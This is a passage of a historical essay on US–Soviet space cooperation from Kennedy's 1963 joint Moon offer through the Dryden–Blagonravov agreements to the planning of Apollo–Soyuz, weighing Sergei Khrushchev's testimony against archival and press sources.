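The oldest Soviet objection was that disarmament had to come first. NASA (1964), in a background paper for President Johnson, called this the basic Soviet line of the previous four years. Its officials supposed that Moscow had exempted exchanges of weather and satellite data because these were so modest. Kennedy might have hoped that the test ban would meet the demand, but Khrushchev told the journalists in October that it did not. He said that the treaty had done good and that conditions for disarmament had improved, but that banning tests was not disarmament and both sides could still improve their weapons with underground explosions. The thaw that had encouraged Kennedy to make the offer therefore fell well short of what Khrushchev had been asking for since 1961. Blagonravov's remark to Dryden in September had hinted at a softer line.

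Soviet secrecy is equally well documented. Khrushchev once suggested that the two countries cooperate in tracking deep-space probes, then withdrew the idea and privately hinted at security reasons. In June 1963, when scientists exchanged results from a Soviet Mars probe and an American Venus probe, the Soviets would not give details of their instruments, so the Americans could not interpret the data properly.

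The reason for Soviet secrecy is less certain. UAWire's *Khrushchev's son*, citing the Russian news agency TASS, reports an interview in which Sergei Khrushchev said his father refused because he feared the Americans would discover how weak the Soviet space programme was. The same worry would have applied to missiles. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev relied on boasting to hide the difference. In October he told the journalists that Soviet rockets were already built and in place. Engineers who worked alongside their Soviet counterparts might have learned enough to doubt such claims. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) adds that some historians think Khrushchev saw the offer as a ploy to open up Soviet society and gain access to its technology.

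The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the country's long-range missiles, were "dead set against such cooperation", according to The Space Review. Their opposition fits their responsibilities, but the evidence is weaker than for the other two reasons, because much of what historians know about the debate inside the Soviet government comes from Sergei Khrushchev.

### Sergei Khrushchev's testimony

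*Soviets Planned to Accept JFK's Joint Lunar Mission Offer* (Sietzen, 1997) reports what Sergei Khrushchev told a reporter in October 1997 about his father's change of mind. According to Sergei, Nikita Khrushchev at first agreed with his military leaders, who warned that a joint flight would let the Americans learn about Soviet rockets. He reconsidered in early November 1963, reasoning that the Americans would get Soviet technology anyway if they wanted it, and that the Soviet Union might get better technology in return. Sergei linked the joint flight to his father's plans to cut the army from 2.5 million men to perhaps 500,000 and move weapons designers into civilian work. Khrushchev's willingness depended heavily on his trust in Kennedy, and he dropped the idea after the assassination.

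According to Smithsonian magazine, Khrushchev called his son to the Kremlin to discuss the offer, and the two agreed that a joint project would greatly reduce the cost of space exploration and keep Soviet prestige intact. If this is right, Khrushchev saw the advantage of sharing prestige much as American supporters of the idea did. Few other sources describe his private view of the offer, so the son's reliability matters a good deal.

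Sergei had unusual access as both a son and an engineer, but he was not a neutral witness. The historian Slava Gerovitch, who interviewed him in 2011, describes him as a designer of control systems at Vladimir Chelomey's bureau, a major competitor of Korolev's. (Smithsonian magazine mistakenly places him in Korolev's bureau.) In Scientific American's *The Moon Landing through Soviet Eyes*, he admitted that he was speaking as a competitor and said Korolev's attempt to reach the Moon had been doomed from the beginning. Someone with that opinion might easily remember his father as open to an alternative.

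He also gave different accounts of his father's reasons. He told The World (2012), a radio programme, that his father decided in 1961 not to compete for the Moon because it would cost too much and he wanted to improve the lives of Soviet citizens. In the TASS interview, he gave fear of exposure as the reason for refusing. These accounts do not necessarily conflict, since Khrushchev could have refused the offer for one reason and reconsidered it for another. But a firm decision not to compete is hard to reconcile with Khrushchev's 1964 approval of a Moon landing, or with Sergei's own remark to Scientific American that his father could not understand why Korolev had lost the race. The date of the change of mind is also uncertain, because Sietzen puts it both in early November and a week before Kennedy's death, which would be the middle of the month.

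Siddiqi told The Space Review that most of what is known about the Soviet response to Kennedy's proposal comes from Sergei Khrushchev. He thinks more evidence probably survives in the Russian State Archive of Contemporary History, which holds the papers of the Department of Defence Industries, the office that supervised space policy. The archive has partly declassified this collection up to 1966, but nobody seems to have searched it for material on the offer. Siddiqi also says it is now clear that Blagonravov had a direct link to people such as Korolev, so the Soviet space leadership would have known what he and Dryden discussed in September. That makes it more plausible that Moscow considered the proposal, but it doesn't show that Nikita Khrushchev accepted it. Sergei Khrushchev's account is believable, but nobody has confirmed it.

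### Washington prepares its proposals

On 12 November 1963, without waiting for a Soviet answer, Kennedy formally instructed Webb to have NASA study possible projects for "substantive cooperation" with the Soviet Union, including work on the Moon programmes. The John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *NSAM 271, Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1963) contains the instruction and NASA's reply. NSAM stands for National Security Action Memorandum, the usual form for a president's orders on foreign and defence policy.

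Kennedy died ten days later, and Johnson continued the study and maintained the offer. On 2 December Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, told a General Assembly committee that Johnson had instructed him to reaffirm the offer. Stevenson added that shorter steps might be possible if giant strides were not, and spoke of work "short of integrating the two national programs." In his State of the Union address in January, Johnson said the United States would go to the Moon with other powers if possible and alone if necessary.

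Webb delivered the full study on 31 January 1964, after consulting the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the White House science office. In it Webb (1964), in *US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, laid down six guidelines for negotiators:

- They should aim at lasting cooperation, not propaganda gains.
- They should press for substantive projects over token ones.
- Each side's obligations should be clear and comparable.
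- No project should make the United States dependent on Soviet performance.
- Negotiators should protect military secrets, and exchange nothing sensitive without comparable information that they could verify.
- Other countries should be able to take part and see the results.

The rule against dependence excluded most of what people had imagined when Kennedy spoke of a joint expedition. Webb rejected putting an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket because each side would need to know the other's equipment in detail and no known Soviet rocket was large enough. He also rejected a scheme that Thomas Turner, an engineer at Republic Aviation, had published in *Life* magazine. Turner wanted the Americans to launch only their lunar lander, which would meet a large Soviet spacecraft in Earth orbit. The Soviet craft would carry the lander to the Moon, an American and a Russian would land together,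 and both would return in the Soviet craft. Webb called the idea ingenious, but it would have left neither country able to reach the Moon alone. By then NASA had placed virtually all its major Apollo contracts.

Webb preferred to build confidence in four steps. The Soviet Union would first catch up on its commitments under the Dryden–Blagonravov agreements. The two sides would then share results from their past manned flights, which the Americans could partly check against other sources. After that they would exchange general descriptions of their Moon programmes, and finally compare plans in enough detail to find duplication and choose joint projects.

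Webb openly acknowledged that exchanging past results would favour his own side, since it would require little new from the United States while "obliging the Soviet Union to present considerable information not previously made available publicly." He also found an exchange of astronauts attractive because it would open up Soviet operations, but officials had told him it might be politically premature. These were reasonable precautions for a government that knew little about the Soviet programme, and they were also what Khrushchev would have feared if he did see the offer as a way to get at Soviet secrets.

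Webb thought unmanned flights in support of a manned landing were the most realistic of some 15 possible projects. The two countries could measure radiation and tiny meteoroids between the Earth and the Moon, examine the lunar surface and look for landing sites. But a country that was well ahead would gain little from the other's data. If the two were level, an unexpected discovery about the surface could decide who landed first, so the country that made it might keep it secret. Agreement would therefore be hardest when both sides most needed the information. Webb also considered a common docking system, which would let either country rescue the other's crews. He concluded that it would appeal to neither side, although the two governments agreed to develop one eight years later.

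### Waiting for a reply

Webb advised against a new high-level approach until the Soviets had been given about three more months to meet their existing commitments, or had answered the offer already made at the UN. On 4 February a White House aide told Bundy that the action was "now with the Soviet Union." He suggested that if Johnson wrote secretly to Khrushchev, Johnson might ask him to oversee the Soviet response personally, because the bureaucracy was slow and mistaken ideas about military security might be holding it up.

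In *Memorandum for the President*, Bundy (1964) recommended on 29 February that Johnson endorse Webb's report. Johnson did so in NSAM 285, which also asked for further recommendations suited to the Soviet attitude on 1 May. On 30 April Webb reported that there had been "no Soviet response to our initiative at the United Nations." The existing agreements had produced little apart from joint tests with an American satellite, Echo II. Webb asked to postpone his recommendations until late June, after Dryden and Blagonravov had met in Geneva.

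The Americans had set a precondition of their own by making performance on the smaller projects a test of good faith. This was prudent, but a programme about prestige now depended on whether Soviet scientists answered letters about weather data. Webb had told Johnson that any significant extension would need Khrushchev's personal support, because the academicians who dealt with Dryden seemed to have limited authority. Another aide wrote in May that NASA should develop a specific new proposal if the next talks were fruitless. Khrushchev approved a Soviet Moon landing before the Americans made any new offer of a joint one.

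### The decision of August 1964

For three years after Kennedy's speech to Congress, the Soviet Union had no approved programme to land people on the Moon, partly because its leaders did not think the Americans were serious. In January 1964 NASA launched a Saturn I rocket that gave the United States greater lifting power than the Soviet Union for the first time. In late May it launched another, carrying a test version of the Apollo capsule. Around this time Korolev made a lunar landing his top priority. Siddiqi finds his reasons unclear, but one of Korolev's engineers thought the May launch might have prompted him.

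Korolev spent about a month gathering support and put his plan to Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 17 July. He estimated the cost at about $4 billion, and Khrushchev agreed to the plan. On 3 August the government made a landing a national priority. According to NASA's documentary history, which reprints Webb's report, the Americans carried out none of his proposals because Moscow chose a crash programme of its own. This can explain why nothing came of the proposals after the summer, but by August the Soviets had already left Kennedy's offer unanswered for more than ten months.

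Siddiqi's account also raises the possibility that the offer delayed the race. If Soviet leaders already doubted that the Americans meant to go to the Moon, Kennedy's proposal to share the landing and Congress's cuts to its budget could have confirmed their doubts. The Space Review leaves open whether Soviet leaders noticed any weakening of support for Apollo.

### Whether Kennedy's death ended a real chance

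Popular accounts often assume that Kennedy's assassination ended the chance of a joint mission. Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal*, for example, says it "ended any prospects" of one. Sergei Khrushchev's testimony supports this view, as does a good deal of other evidence. Kennedy was still interested ten days before he died, and in October Nikita Khrushchev had avoided ruling out a joint mission. The Soviet Union had no approved landing programme to give up, and Khrushchev had pressing uses for the money a landing would take. Sietzen suggests that if Kennedy had visited Moscow in 1964 or early in a second term, the two leaders might have settled the matter in person.

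Much of the evidence suggests otherwise. Khrushchev sent no answer in the nine weeks between the speech and Kennedy's death. Johnson then repeated the offer twice in public, and Khrushchev did not respond to him either. His lack of a personal relationship with Johnson may partly explain this, but if he wanted cheaper exploration and American technology, he still had reason to reply. The following summer, he agreed to Korolev's request for $4 billion. His colleagues removed him from power that October, so even if he had been willing, he would have had less than a year to commit his military and designers to a project that outsiders could inspect.

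Kennedy would have faced obstacles at home as well, including Congress's restriction on joint landings. Webb drew up his guidelines under Johnson, but he did so on Kennedy's instruction, and the same departments would probably have given Kennedy similar advice. Kennedy's assassination also strengthened the case for going alone. It made Apollo a memorial to him and, according to The Space Review, protected the program from serious cuts for about five years.

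Kennedy's death probably ended some chance of a Soviet reply and of private talks between two leaders who had begun to trust each other. A shared landing was much less likely than either, because both governments would have had to overrule their military advisers and Kennedy would also have needed the consent of Congress. If he had lived, the most likely result would have been an exchange of data on radiation and landing sites, which Dryden and Blagonravov could have arranged through their existing channel.

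## The Dryden–Blagonravov agreements, 1962–1965

While Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon expedition went unanswered, the United States and the Soviet Union were already working together in space on a much smaller scale. Blagonravov and Dryden, the deputy head of NASA, negotiated what became known as the Dryden–Blagonravov agreements, which covered weather satellites, the Earth's magnetic field, communications and space medicine. The fullest account of the talks is the NASA history on Apollo Explorer.

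### How the talks opened

The Soviet position had begun to soften before John Glenn flew. In October 1961 a Communist Party congress called for more cooperation with other countries in science and technology, and in December Soviet delegates ended their boycott of the UN committee on outer space. Khrushchev's offer to pool efforts, made after Glenn's flight of 20 February 1962, therefore followed a policy his party had already adopted.

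Glenn's flight made it easier for the Americans to accept. At the same congress, the cosmonaut Gherman Titov had mocked the first two American astronauts, who had flown into space without orbiting. The day after the flight, Kennedy told reporters that the Americans now had "more chips on the table."

Kennedy's immediate promise of concrete proposals surprised NASA. Arnold Frutkin, who ran the agency's international programmes, drew up a list of possible projects, but neither he nor Dryden dealt directly with Kennedy or his staff. They did not know whether the president would give up other parts of the space programme for closer cooperation, so Frutkin kept the list cautious. According to Apollo Explorer, specialists rather than heads of state would negotiate, neither country would fit its instruments into the other's spacecraft, and each would give data in return for data.

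Eugene Skolnikoff, a former science aide in Kennedy's White House, later complained that NASA had offered only the projects that suited it and had avoided joint development. Frutkin did not dispute the facts, but he thought NASA should propose what was possible rather than what was merely idealistic and dramatic.

Khrushchev accepted most of the American topics on 20 March and added the rescue of cosmonauts and space law. He no longer required disarmament before any cooperation could begin, which left room for a modest technical agreement. He wrote that cooperation would stay limited until there was a disarmament agreement, but that afterwards the two countries might build spacecraft together for the Moon, Venus and Mars.

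### Two negotiators with little authority

Dryden was a research scientist who had directed the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which became NASA. *Hugh L. Dryden's Career in Aviation and Space* (Gorn, 1996) describes him as a pioneer of aeronautics. Blagonravov was an academician and a lieutenant general of artillery. When they first met, in New York on 27 March 1962, Dryden concluded that Blagonravov had left Moscow too early to receive more than a few instructions about the Kennedy–Khrushchev letters.

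Blagonravov raised American nuclear tests and, briefly, reconnaissance satellites. Dryden answered that he had authority only over technical matters, and Frutkin recalled that Blagonravov took this philosophically and did not bring up such subjects again. The Soviet delegation wanted the press statement to name either every topic in the two leaders' letters, along with reconnaissance satellites, or none. The statement named none. But Blagonravov was willing to settle the projects one at a time. Dryden thought this a good sign, because it meant that the Soviets were no longer asking for a pledge on reconnaissance satellites before agreeing to anything else.

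Dryden's instructions were also vague. On 18 May he asked George McGhee, an under-secretary of state, whether Kennedy wanted real cooperation or propaganda, since the answer would affect how he negotiated. McGhee assured him that the president would go as far as the Soviets would. Dryden never got to ask Kennedy directly.

Blagonravov had even less freedom. In the background paper that Webb sent to President Johnson in January 1964, NASA described the Academy as apparently "once removed" from the Soviet space programme and noted that its scientists often seemed poorly informed about flight hardware. Dryden told a Senate committee in 1963 that he thought Moscow had given a group of internationally minded scientists a chance to see what they could arrange, and that politicians might stop them at any point. Frutkin doubted that the scientists formed a separate group. He believed scientists in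 any country behaved much like other patriotic citizens when national interests were at stake.

### The accord of 8 June 1962

The two men failed to reach agreement in Washington at the beginning of May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. They resumed in Geneva at the end of the month, alongside a meeting of a UN subcommittee, and signed a joint memorandum on 8 June. AIP's *International Cooperation in Space Research* (1963), an article in the American Institute of Physics magazine Physics Today, gives the terms:

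- **Weather.** The two countries would open a communications link and exchange cloud pictures from their experimental satellites, together with ordinary weather charts. Within two years they would coordinate the launch of working weather satellites and share the data fully.
- **Magnetic survey.** Each country would launch a satellite carrying magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, during a period of low solar activity in 1964 and 1965. They would exchange the processed data to map the Earth's magnetic field.
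- **Communications.** They would bounce radio signals off Echo II, an American balloon satellite with a reflective metal skin. They would also consider later experiments with satellites that carried their own transmitters.

In July the State Department told Kennedy that these arrangements were "quite limited in scope" and carefully drawn up to benefit both sides. The Soviets had seemed anxious to reach agreement, but they were plainly not interested in sharing tracking stations, and the negotiators had reached no conclusions on space medicine or joint observation of space probes. The department also did not want people abroad to think the accord was a bigger step than it was. *Bilateral Talks Concerning US-USSR Cooperation in Outer Space Activities* (Bundy, 1962) conveyed Kennedy's approval of this low-key approach. The American government was therefore not trying to gain much prestige from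 the accord.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 memorandum

Either government could propose changes within two months, but neither did. Keldysh formally confirmed the accord for the Academy on 18 October 1962, four days before Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. Webb replied on 30 October, after the worst of the crisis had passed. Kennedy had meanwhile ordered a halt to further action on the accord until the two countries settled the Cuban situation. The White House also forbade publicity, and the two countries did not jointly announce the accord at the UN until 5 December.

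The Americans therefore suspended the work, though only for a few weeks. The accord probably survived because the crisis fell between rounds of talks, after the negotiators had agreed on the text. Neither government had to make a concession to keep it, and neither depended on it for anything important enough for the other to withhold. Dryden soon proposed another meeting in January. Blagonravov asked for March, and Dryden agreed but requested more technical experts so that the talks would be more substantial.

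Dryden and Blagonravov met in Rome from 11 to 20 March 1963. The US Air Force had already told Dryden what he could not negotiate. *Lt Col Trakowski's Conference with Dr. Dryden* (Worthman, 1963) describes how an Air Force officer rebuked him for a joke about switching off an American weather satellite's sensors over the Soviet Union. The officer reminded him that the right to observe from space, inspections of launch stands and advance notice of launches were not negotiable. Dryden said he would do the talking and the other members of his delegation would speak only when he called on them.

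The negotiators planned to test the weather link in January 1964, exchange weather maps and a few satellite pictures in the first half of the year, and begin a full exchange in the second half. The pictures would have to arrive within six hours to help forecasters. The Soviet delegates admitted that they had no satellite data to send yet. They had tested some components on large spacecraft, expected to launch their first working weather satellite at the end of 1963, and hoped for usable pictures by the middle of 1964.

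The two sides did not agree on the magnetic survey until their final meeting in Geneva on 24 May. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1963), Blagonravov had tried to get all three projects approved before then, but the Academy wanted to hear from him in person because of what he called its internal problems. He also seemed to have instructions to keep the matter low-key. The memorandum of understanding took effect on 1 August, and the two governments announced it on 16 August. The test ban treaty had just raised hopes of better relations, and The New York Times called joint crewed flights "a logical outgrowth" of the agreement.

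### What the projects delivered

The communication tests came closest of the three projects to what the two sides had promised. On 25 January 1964, NASA launched Echo II, a balloon that inflated to 41 metres across. Soviet observatories watched it inflate, and three photographed it. From 22 February into March, the Jodrell Bank radio telescope in England and the Zimenki observatory at Gorki University held 34 communication sessions using the balloon. In March, Dryden told the Senate that this was a pioneer venture, "designed as a coordinated rather than joint effort," and noted that the Soviets had renamed Echo II the "Friendly Sputnik."

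A year later Dryden was less enthusiastic. He said the Soviets had kept their commitments on optical tracking but had not supplied radar data, which NASA would have liked most but the Soviets had never promised. The signals had gone in only one direction, at less interesting frequencies than NASA wanted, and the ground equipment was limited. He did not want to overstate the technical benefit, but thought the tests had been useful practice in organising something with the Soviet Union. The Apollo Explorer text gives both statements, and the second is probably the better guide, since Dryden had seen the results by then.

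The weather exchange mattered most in practice, and it fell furthest behind schedule. The cable between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, began carrying data in October 1964, nine months after the date set for testing it. The Americans called it the "cold line," to distinguish it from the emergency "hot line" between the two governments. At first it carried conventional weather data but no Soviet satellite pictures. Under a second memorandum, drafted in June 1964 and dated by NASA to 5 November, the two sides were to review the exchange early in 1965.

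Dryden cabled Blagonravov twice that spring to arrange the review, and hoped to negotiate at a scientific conference in Argentina. On 8 May, two days before the conference, Blagonravov replied that he could not bring the necessary experts. When the Americans pointed out that some Soviet experts were there, he told them privately that he had no authority to negotiate on any subject. According to NASA's *Status of US-USSR bilateral negotiations* (1965), a memorandum that Frutkin sent to other agencies in June, Blagonravov then told Dryden that the Soviet weather service had not sent satellite pictures because they were not as good as the American ones and did not meet the agreed specifications. He said the service was reluctant to send poor pictures that might raise doubts about whether the exchange was equal, and he expected suitable ones before the end of the year.

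NASA did not quite believe Blagonravov. Frutkin thought it more likely that the Soviet Union had not yet established a weather satellite system. Both explanations could be true, since the Soviets had said in Rome that they were testing components, and a test could have produced pictures too poor to send. If Blagonravov was telling the truth, the exchange was embarrassing the Soviets by showing that they were behind, and they chose to miss a deadline rather than let the Americans compare the pictures.

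Frutkin wrote that from 1 July the Soviets could be considered in default, and that NASA might have to suspend the exchange of ordinary weather data until satellite pictures arrived. An Air Force colonel who forwarded the memorandum thought Khrushchev's successors were "putting the screws to" Blagonravov, and called the delay "most unfortunate." He did not say why, but the Air Force had an interest in the Soviets sending pictures taken from orbit, because a government that openly did so would find it harder to object to American reconnaissance satellites.

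The exchange began about two years late. *Russian Move Welcomed*, in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that the first Soviet satellite data reached Washington over the cold line in August 1966, surprising and pleasing American weather officials. The data came from Cosmos 122, which NZPA-Reuter's *Weather Data From Sputniks* described as Russia's first serious venture of its kind. That description gives some support to Frutkin's suspicion. *Kosmos 122*, an account of the satellite, says the Americans received its infrared pictures from mid-September until late October, so the August transmissions may have contained other data.

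The magnetic survey, whose purpose was to obtain satellite measurements, produced less. By March 1965 the two countries had exchanged data from magnetic observatories on the ground, but the *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* reports that they had exchanged no satellite data on the magnetosphere, the region of space where the Earth's magnetic field dominates.

Space medicine was added later. Khrushchev had proposed it in 1962, but Blagonravov's delegation had seemed hesitant to discuss it in New York. In Geneva in June 1964 the two sides agreed to publish a joint review of space biology and medicine, and in October 1965 they formalised the plan. Dryden said the subject had a considerable bearing on crewed flight, although nobody at Geneva had discussed a joint crewed flight. Soviet replies sometimes took as long as two years, and the review came out in three volumes, as *Foundations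 of Space Biology and Medicine*, in 1975 and 1976.

### Why parallel cooperation suited both sides

In March 1965 Dryden described the arrangement to Congress as "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation." This was parallel cooperation, and it required little of either government. Dryden said the Soviets had never responded to any proposal that would expose their hardware to American view. They could take part in experiments with a balloon that reflected radio waves without exposing hardware, by observing it with their own instruments and choosing which results to send.

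The method also suited the Americans because it fit NASA's general rules for working with other countries. According to *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, NASA set these rules in its first year. Partners had to agree on specific projects, pay for their own contributions and publish the results. NASA later added a requirement for simple technical connections between the contributions, originally to make projects easier to manage, and found that this also helped prevent unwanted technology transfer. The military limits on Dryden in Rome also favored this method.

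A serious weakness of parallel cooperation was that neither country lost much when the other failed to deliver, because neither relied on the other's work. NASA flew its own weather satellites whether or not Soviet pictures came, so the strongest penalty Frutkin could suggest in 1965 was to stop sending ordinary weather data. Kennedy's joint expedition would have made the two countries depend on each other, which would have given both governments a stronger reason to keep their promises but also made the project far riskier to start.

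### Prestige, trust and what the talks left behind

The agreements did very little for prestige. Newspapers covered the announcements, and the Soviet news agency TASS predicted a "great contribution to the conquest of the universe," but the two countries achieved nothing that the public could watch. Both governments also kept publicity down, and the Soviets had asked at the start that the talks not take place "in a goldfish bowl." American politicians could not be sure of gaining from the agreements either. William Minshall, a congressman from Ohio, polled about 20,000 of his constituents in 1962 and found 47 percent against cooperating with the Soviets in space. His constituents were not a national sample, and according to NASA's history, the wider public mildly favoured cooperation if it did not delay the Moon landing.

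The agreements had a mixed effect on trust. Dryden and Blagonravov worked well together, and in 1965 Blagonravov admitted that he had no authority and might soon resign as chairman of the Academy's space commission. But experience with the agreements made NASA more cautious. In 1964 Dryden still foresaw "a very slow widening of the area of cooperation," but when a congressional committee asked him the next year whether to expect more competition, he said yes, as near as NASA could tell. Dryden had been seriously ill with cancer since late 1961 and died on 2 December 1965.

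Some of the practical arrangements lasted. In Rome the delegations spent two days on formalities at the two embassies, then compared drafts point by point until they agreed on texts in English and Russian. NASA's history describes this as a precedent for later talks. Each joint working group had an American and a Soviet chairman. NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971) shows that the weather exchange was still running in January 1971, when the two countries agreed to improve it. According to Apollo Explorer, when Thomas Paine, then the head of NASA, tried to revive cooperation in the spring of 1969, he first wrote to Blagonravov, who still chaired the space commission.

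These contacts made it easier to start again, but they do not explain why the next attempt succeeded. NASA's history calls Paine's success with Soviet officials "vastly different" from the previous twelve years. Frutkin, who attended both sets of talks, said the docking discussions of October 1970 were unlike anything before them. He recalled that in the earlier period NASA had met only the Academy's most senior figures and had not felt it was dealing with people who worked with the hardware.

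## How the two sides agreed on and designed Apollo–Soyuz, 1969–1975

American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, between Dryden's last meeting with Blagonravov and the docking talks of October 1970. Many in Congress had disliked Kennedy's offer because it would have given away a victory, and the landing removed that objection. It also ended Soviet hopes of landing first. Relations between the two countries were beginning to ease, but the two governments still needed a project that people in both space programmes thought worth the trouble.

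### Paine's letters and the idea of rescue

Thomas Paine became head of NASA in March 1969. According to Apollo Explorer, he decided that the time had come "to stop waving the Russian flag" and using the Soviet threat to justify the agency. In late July, while flying with President Richard Nixon towards the splashdown of Apollo 11, he argued for substantial joint projects with Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, encouraged him to go on. In a directive summarised by the National Security Archive, Nixon later chose to work through diplomats and technical agencies at the same time. He did not want to approach the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, until a concrete proposal was likely to succeed.

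The Soviets politely refused Paine's first offers. Blagonravov declined an invitation to watch the launch of Apollo 11. Keldysh, the Academy's president, turned down a place for Soviet instruments on Viking, an American mission to Mars, because the instruments would only have duplicated NASA's measurements. Meanwhile a committee of American officials suggested docking equipment that would let each country rescue the other's crews. Paine, who had testified earlier in the day about Apollo 13, raised the idea with Blagonravov over dinner in New York on 24 April 1970. Apollo 13's crew had barely got home after an oxygen tank burst.

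Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, put the case more bluntly in Moscow that May. He described the plot of *Marooned*, a recent film in which a cosmonaut brings oxygen to an astronaut stranded in orbit. Handler recalled that the idea of an American film with a Soviet hero came to his hosts as "a visible and distinct shock." In July the Soviet embassy told him the Soviet Academy was prepared to discuss common docking mechanisms. Paine then proposed that a Soyuz dock with Skylab, the space station NASA planned to launch in 1973. He made the offer specific to avoid long discussions in which everyone agreed to cooperate and nothing happened. The offer crossed in the post with a letter from Keldysh proposing talks in Moscow.

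Rescuing each other's crews was not a very practical reason to cooperate. Leroy Roberts, a planner at NASA headquarters, studied the idea in August 1970 and concluded that rescue would work mostly in one direction. An Apollo could reach a disabled Soyuz, but a Soyuz could hardly take three Americans on board unless it launched without a crew. The two craft normally flew in different orbits, and Soyuz could not go to the Moon. To help a Soviet crew, NASA would have needed Soviet flight plans well in advance and a spare Apollo ready to launch, which it could also have used to rescue its own astronauts. Roberts saw more promise in a common system for future space stations.

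Arnold Frutkin warned reporters not to make too much of rescue, but demonstrating that rescue in space was possible became the project's official goal, according to RussianSpaceWeb, which also lists the 1975 flight as the last Apollo mission. The flight could therefore test equipment for later spacecraft, but it could not establish a working rescue service between Apollo and Soyuz. Rescue was a long-term aim that neither government had to be embarrassed about, and this probably mattered as much as its practical value.

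### Moscow, October 1970

Before the NASA delegation left for Moscow, American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers warned it that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts." Robert Gilruth, who had been doubtful about combining the two countries' equipment in 1963, led the group. On the first morning, according to Apollo Explorer, their hosts took them to Star City, the cosmonaut training centre outside Moscow. Glynn Lunney, a NASA flight director, lay in the commander's couch of a Soyuz simulator while the cosmonaut Vladimir Shatalov explained the instruments. Until then the delegates had followed Soviet spaceflight mainly through the American trade press. Even after the visit, NASA's drawings of a Soyuz docking mechanism were based on a craft 2.08 metres across, when the actual width was 2.2 metres.

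Over the next two days each side explained how its spacecraft found each other and docked. Caldwell Johnson, a NASA designer, described the faults of the American equipment as well as its successes. Vladimir Syromyatnikov, the leading Soviet specialist on docking, explained the Soyuz mechanism then in use and a new one that had not yet flown. The Soviets handed over four papers on docking, rendezvous and radar. Five years earlier, Dryden had complained that the Soviets never responded to proposals that would expose their hardware.

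Konstantin Feoktistov, a cosmonaut who had done much of the design work on Soyuz, brought a draft agreement to the final session. Lunney estimated that the two sides signed 98 percent of it unchanged. They set up three working groups, on the Dryden–Blagonravov model, to make rendezvous methods, radio and guidance equipment, and docking hardware compatible. The agreement committed them only to study systems for future spacecraft, not to fly together.

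### The proposal for a joint flight

George Low, NASA's acting head after Paine resigned, went to Moscow in January 1971, when relations were tense. A Soviet court had sentenced two Jewish defendants to death for trying to hijack an aircraft, and militants in the United States were bombing Soviet offices. Moscow had warned that it could not guarantee the safety of American officials. Low found no coolness among the scientists, which suggests that not every diplomatic dispute affected the talks. But he also had unusually strong support from Kissinger, who had told him, "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do."

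Kissinger, one of the main architects of détente, approved the docking project but rejected the hope that engineers' trust would spread to other matters. According to Apollo Explorer, his one request was that NASA's people not encourage the idea that, because they could reach technical agreements, they could also solve political problems. He thought some astronauts had made diplomats' work harder by saying such things.

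Low and Keldysh initialled an agreement covering weather satellites, weather rockets, research on the natural environment, space exploration and space medicine. In the text NASA released in March, the Soviet Academy promised about three grams of lunar soil from its unmanned probe Luna 16. NASA promised about three grams from an Apollo 12 core and about three more from other samples.

In a private meeting on 20 January, Low made the bolder suggestion that they stop planning for future spacecraft and dock an Apollo with a Soyuz. Gilruth's engineers had worked out the idea over the winter because they thought specialists would make better progress with real machines. Their guidelines called for a public demonstration in which both countries could show "equal skill and effort." Keldysh and Feoktistov were intrigued but had no authority to agree, and Keldysh asked Low to keep the conversation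 private. During the same visit, Low gave the cosmonauts a plaque for a museum to Yuri Gagarin, and he wrote afterwards that they were plainly pleased that Americans recognised them as first in space. Their reaction supports Larson and Shevchenko's view of what such projects can offer a rival, though it is evidence only about the people who were there.

The next steps were slow. A letter between Gilruth's office in Houston and the Academy took almost a month to pass through two sets of diplomats and translators. In May the Soviets postponed a meeting at short notice without explaining that they were preparing a crewed launch. The working groups met in Houston in June, and over the following months they planned a docking between an Apollo spacecraft and Salyut, the first Soviet space station.

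### Soyuz replaces Salyut, and the summit approves

By the spring of 1972 the White House wanted an agreement for Nixon's Moscow summit in May, and Kissinger asked NASA for a firm recommendation by 15 April. Low flew to Moscow in secret, with a cover story about family business. He believed the flight was technically possible but doubted that the two organisations could manage it together.

Vladimir Kotelnikov, standing in for Keldysh, opened the talks with the unexpected news that the Soviets had decided not to use Salyut, because it had only one docking port and a second would be difficult and expensive to add. They offered a Soyuz instead, and Low accepted immediately. According to Apollo Explorer, he and Frutkin saw an advantage in the change, because a flight to Salyut would have drawn attention to the Soviet lead in space stations. The crews could still visit each other, which was what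 the public would notice.

The negotiation over management was much harder. Both sides quibbled over single sentences, and a passage that seemed settled in English sometimes had a different meaning when translated back from Russian. Low told the Soviets that without firm commitments on organisation, documents and schedules, he would advise Nixon against the flight. He also complained that they had not answered his requests for regular telephone contact, and Kotelnikov promised to settle that at once. The two sides agreed on 17 points, ranging from joint testing to crew training.

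Low then told Kissinger that a flight in 1975 was a realistic goal. Nixon and Kosygin signed the space agreement on 24 May 1972. Its article on docking, which Gizmodo reprints, called for a first flight in 1975 in which the crews would visit each other's spacecraft, on the principles Low had negotiated in April. The engineers had begun the project before the summit was in prospect, and Nixon and Kosygin gave it government backing and a date, which Kennedy's offer had never had.

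### A docking mechanism that either craft could use

In every earlier docking, one spacecraft carried a probe and the other a cone, called a drogue, to receive it. Two craft with the same part could not dock. Johnson argued in Moscow that this had been tolerable while each country docked only its own craft in fixed pairs, but that future vehicles should be able to dock with any other of their class. The Apollo probe also blocked the tunnel until the crew removed it. The Soyuz mechanism then in use had no tunnel, so cosmonauts had to go outside to change ships.

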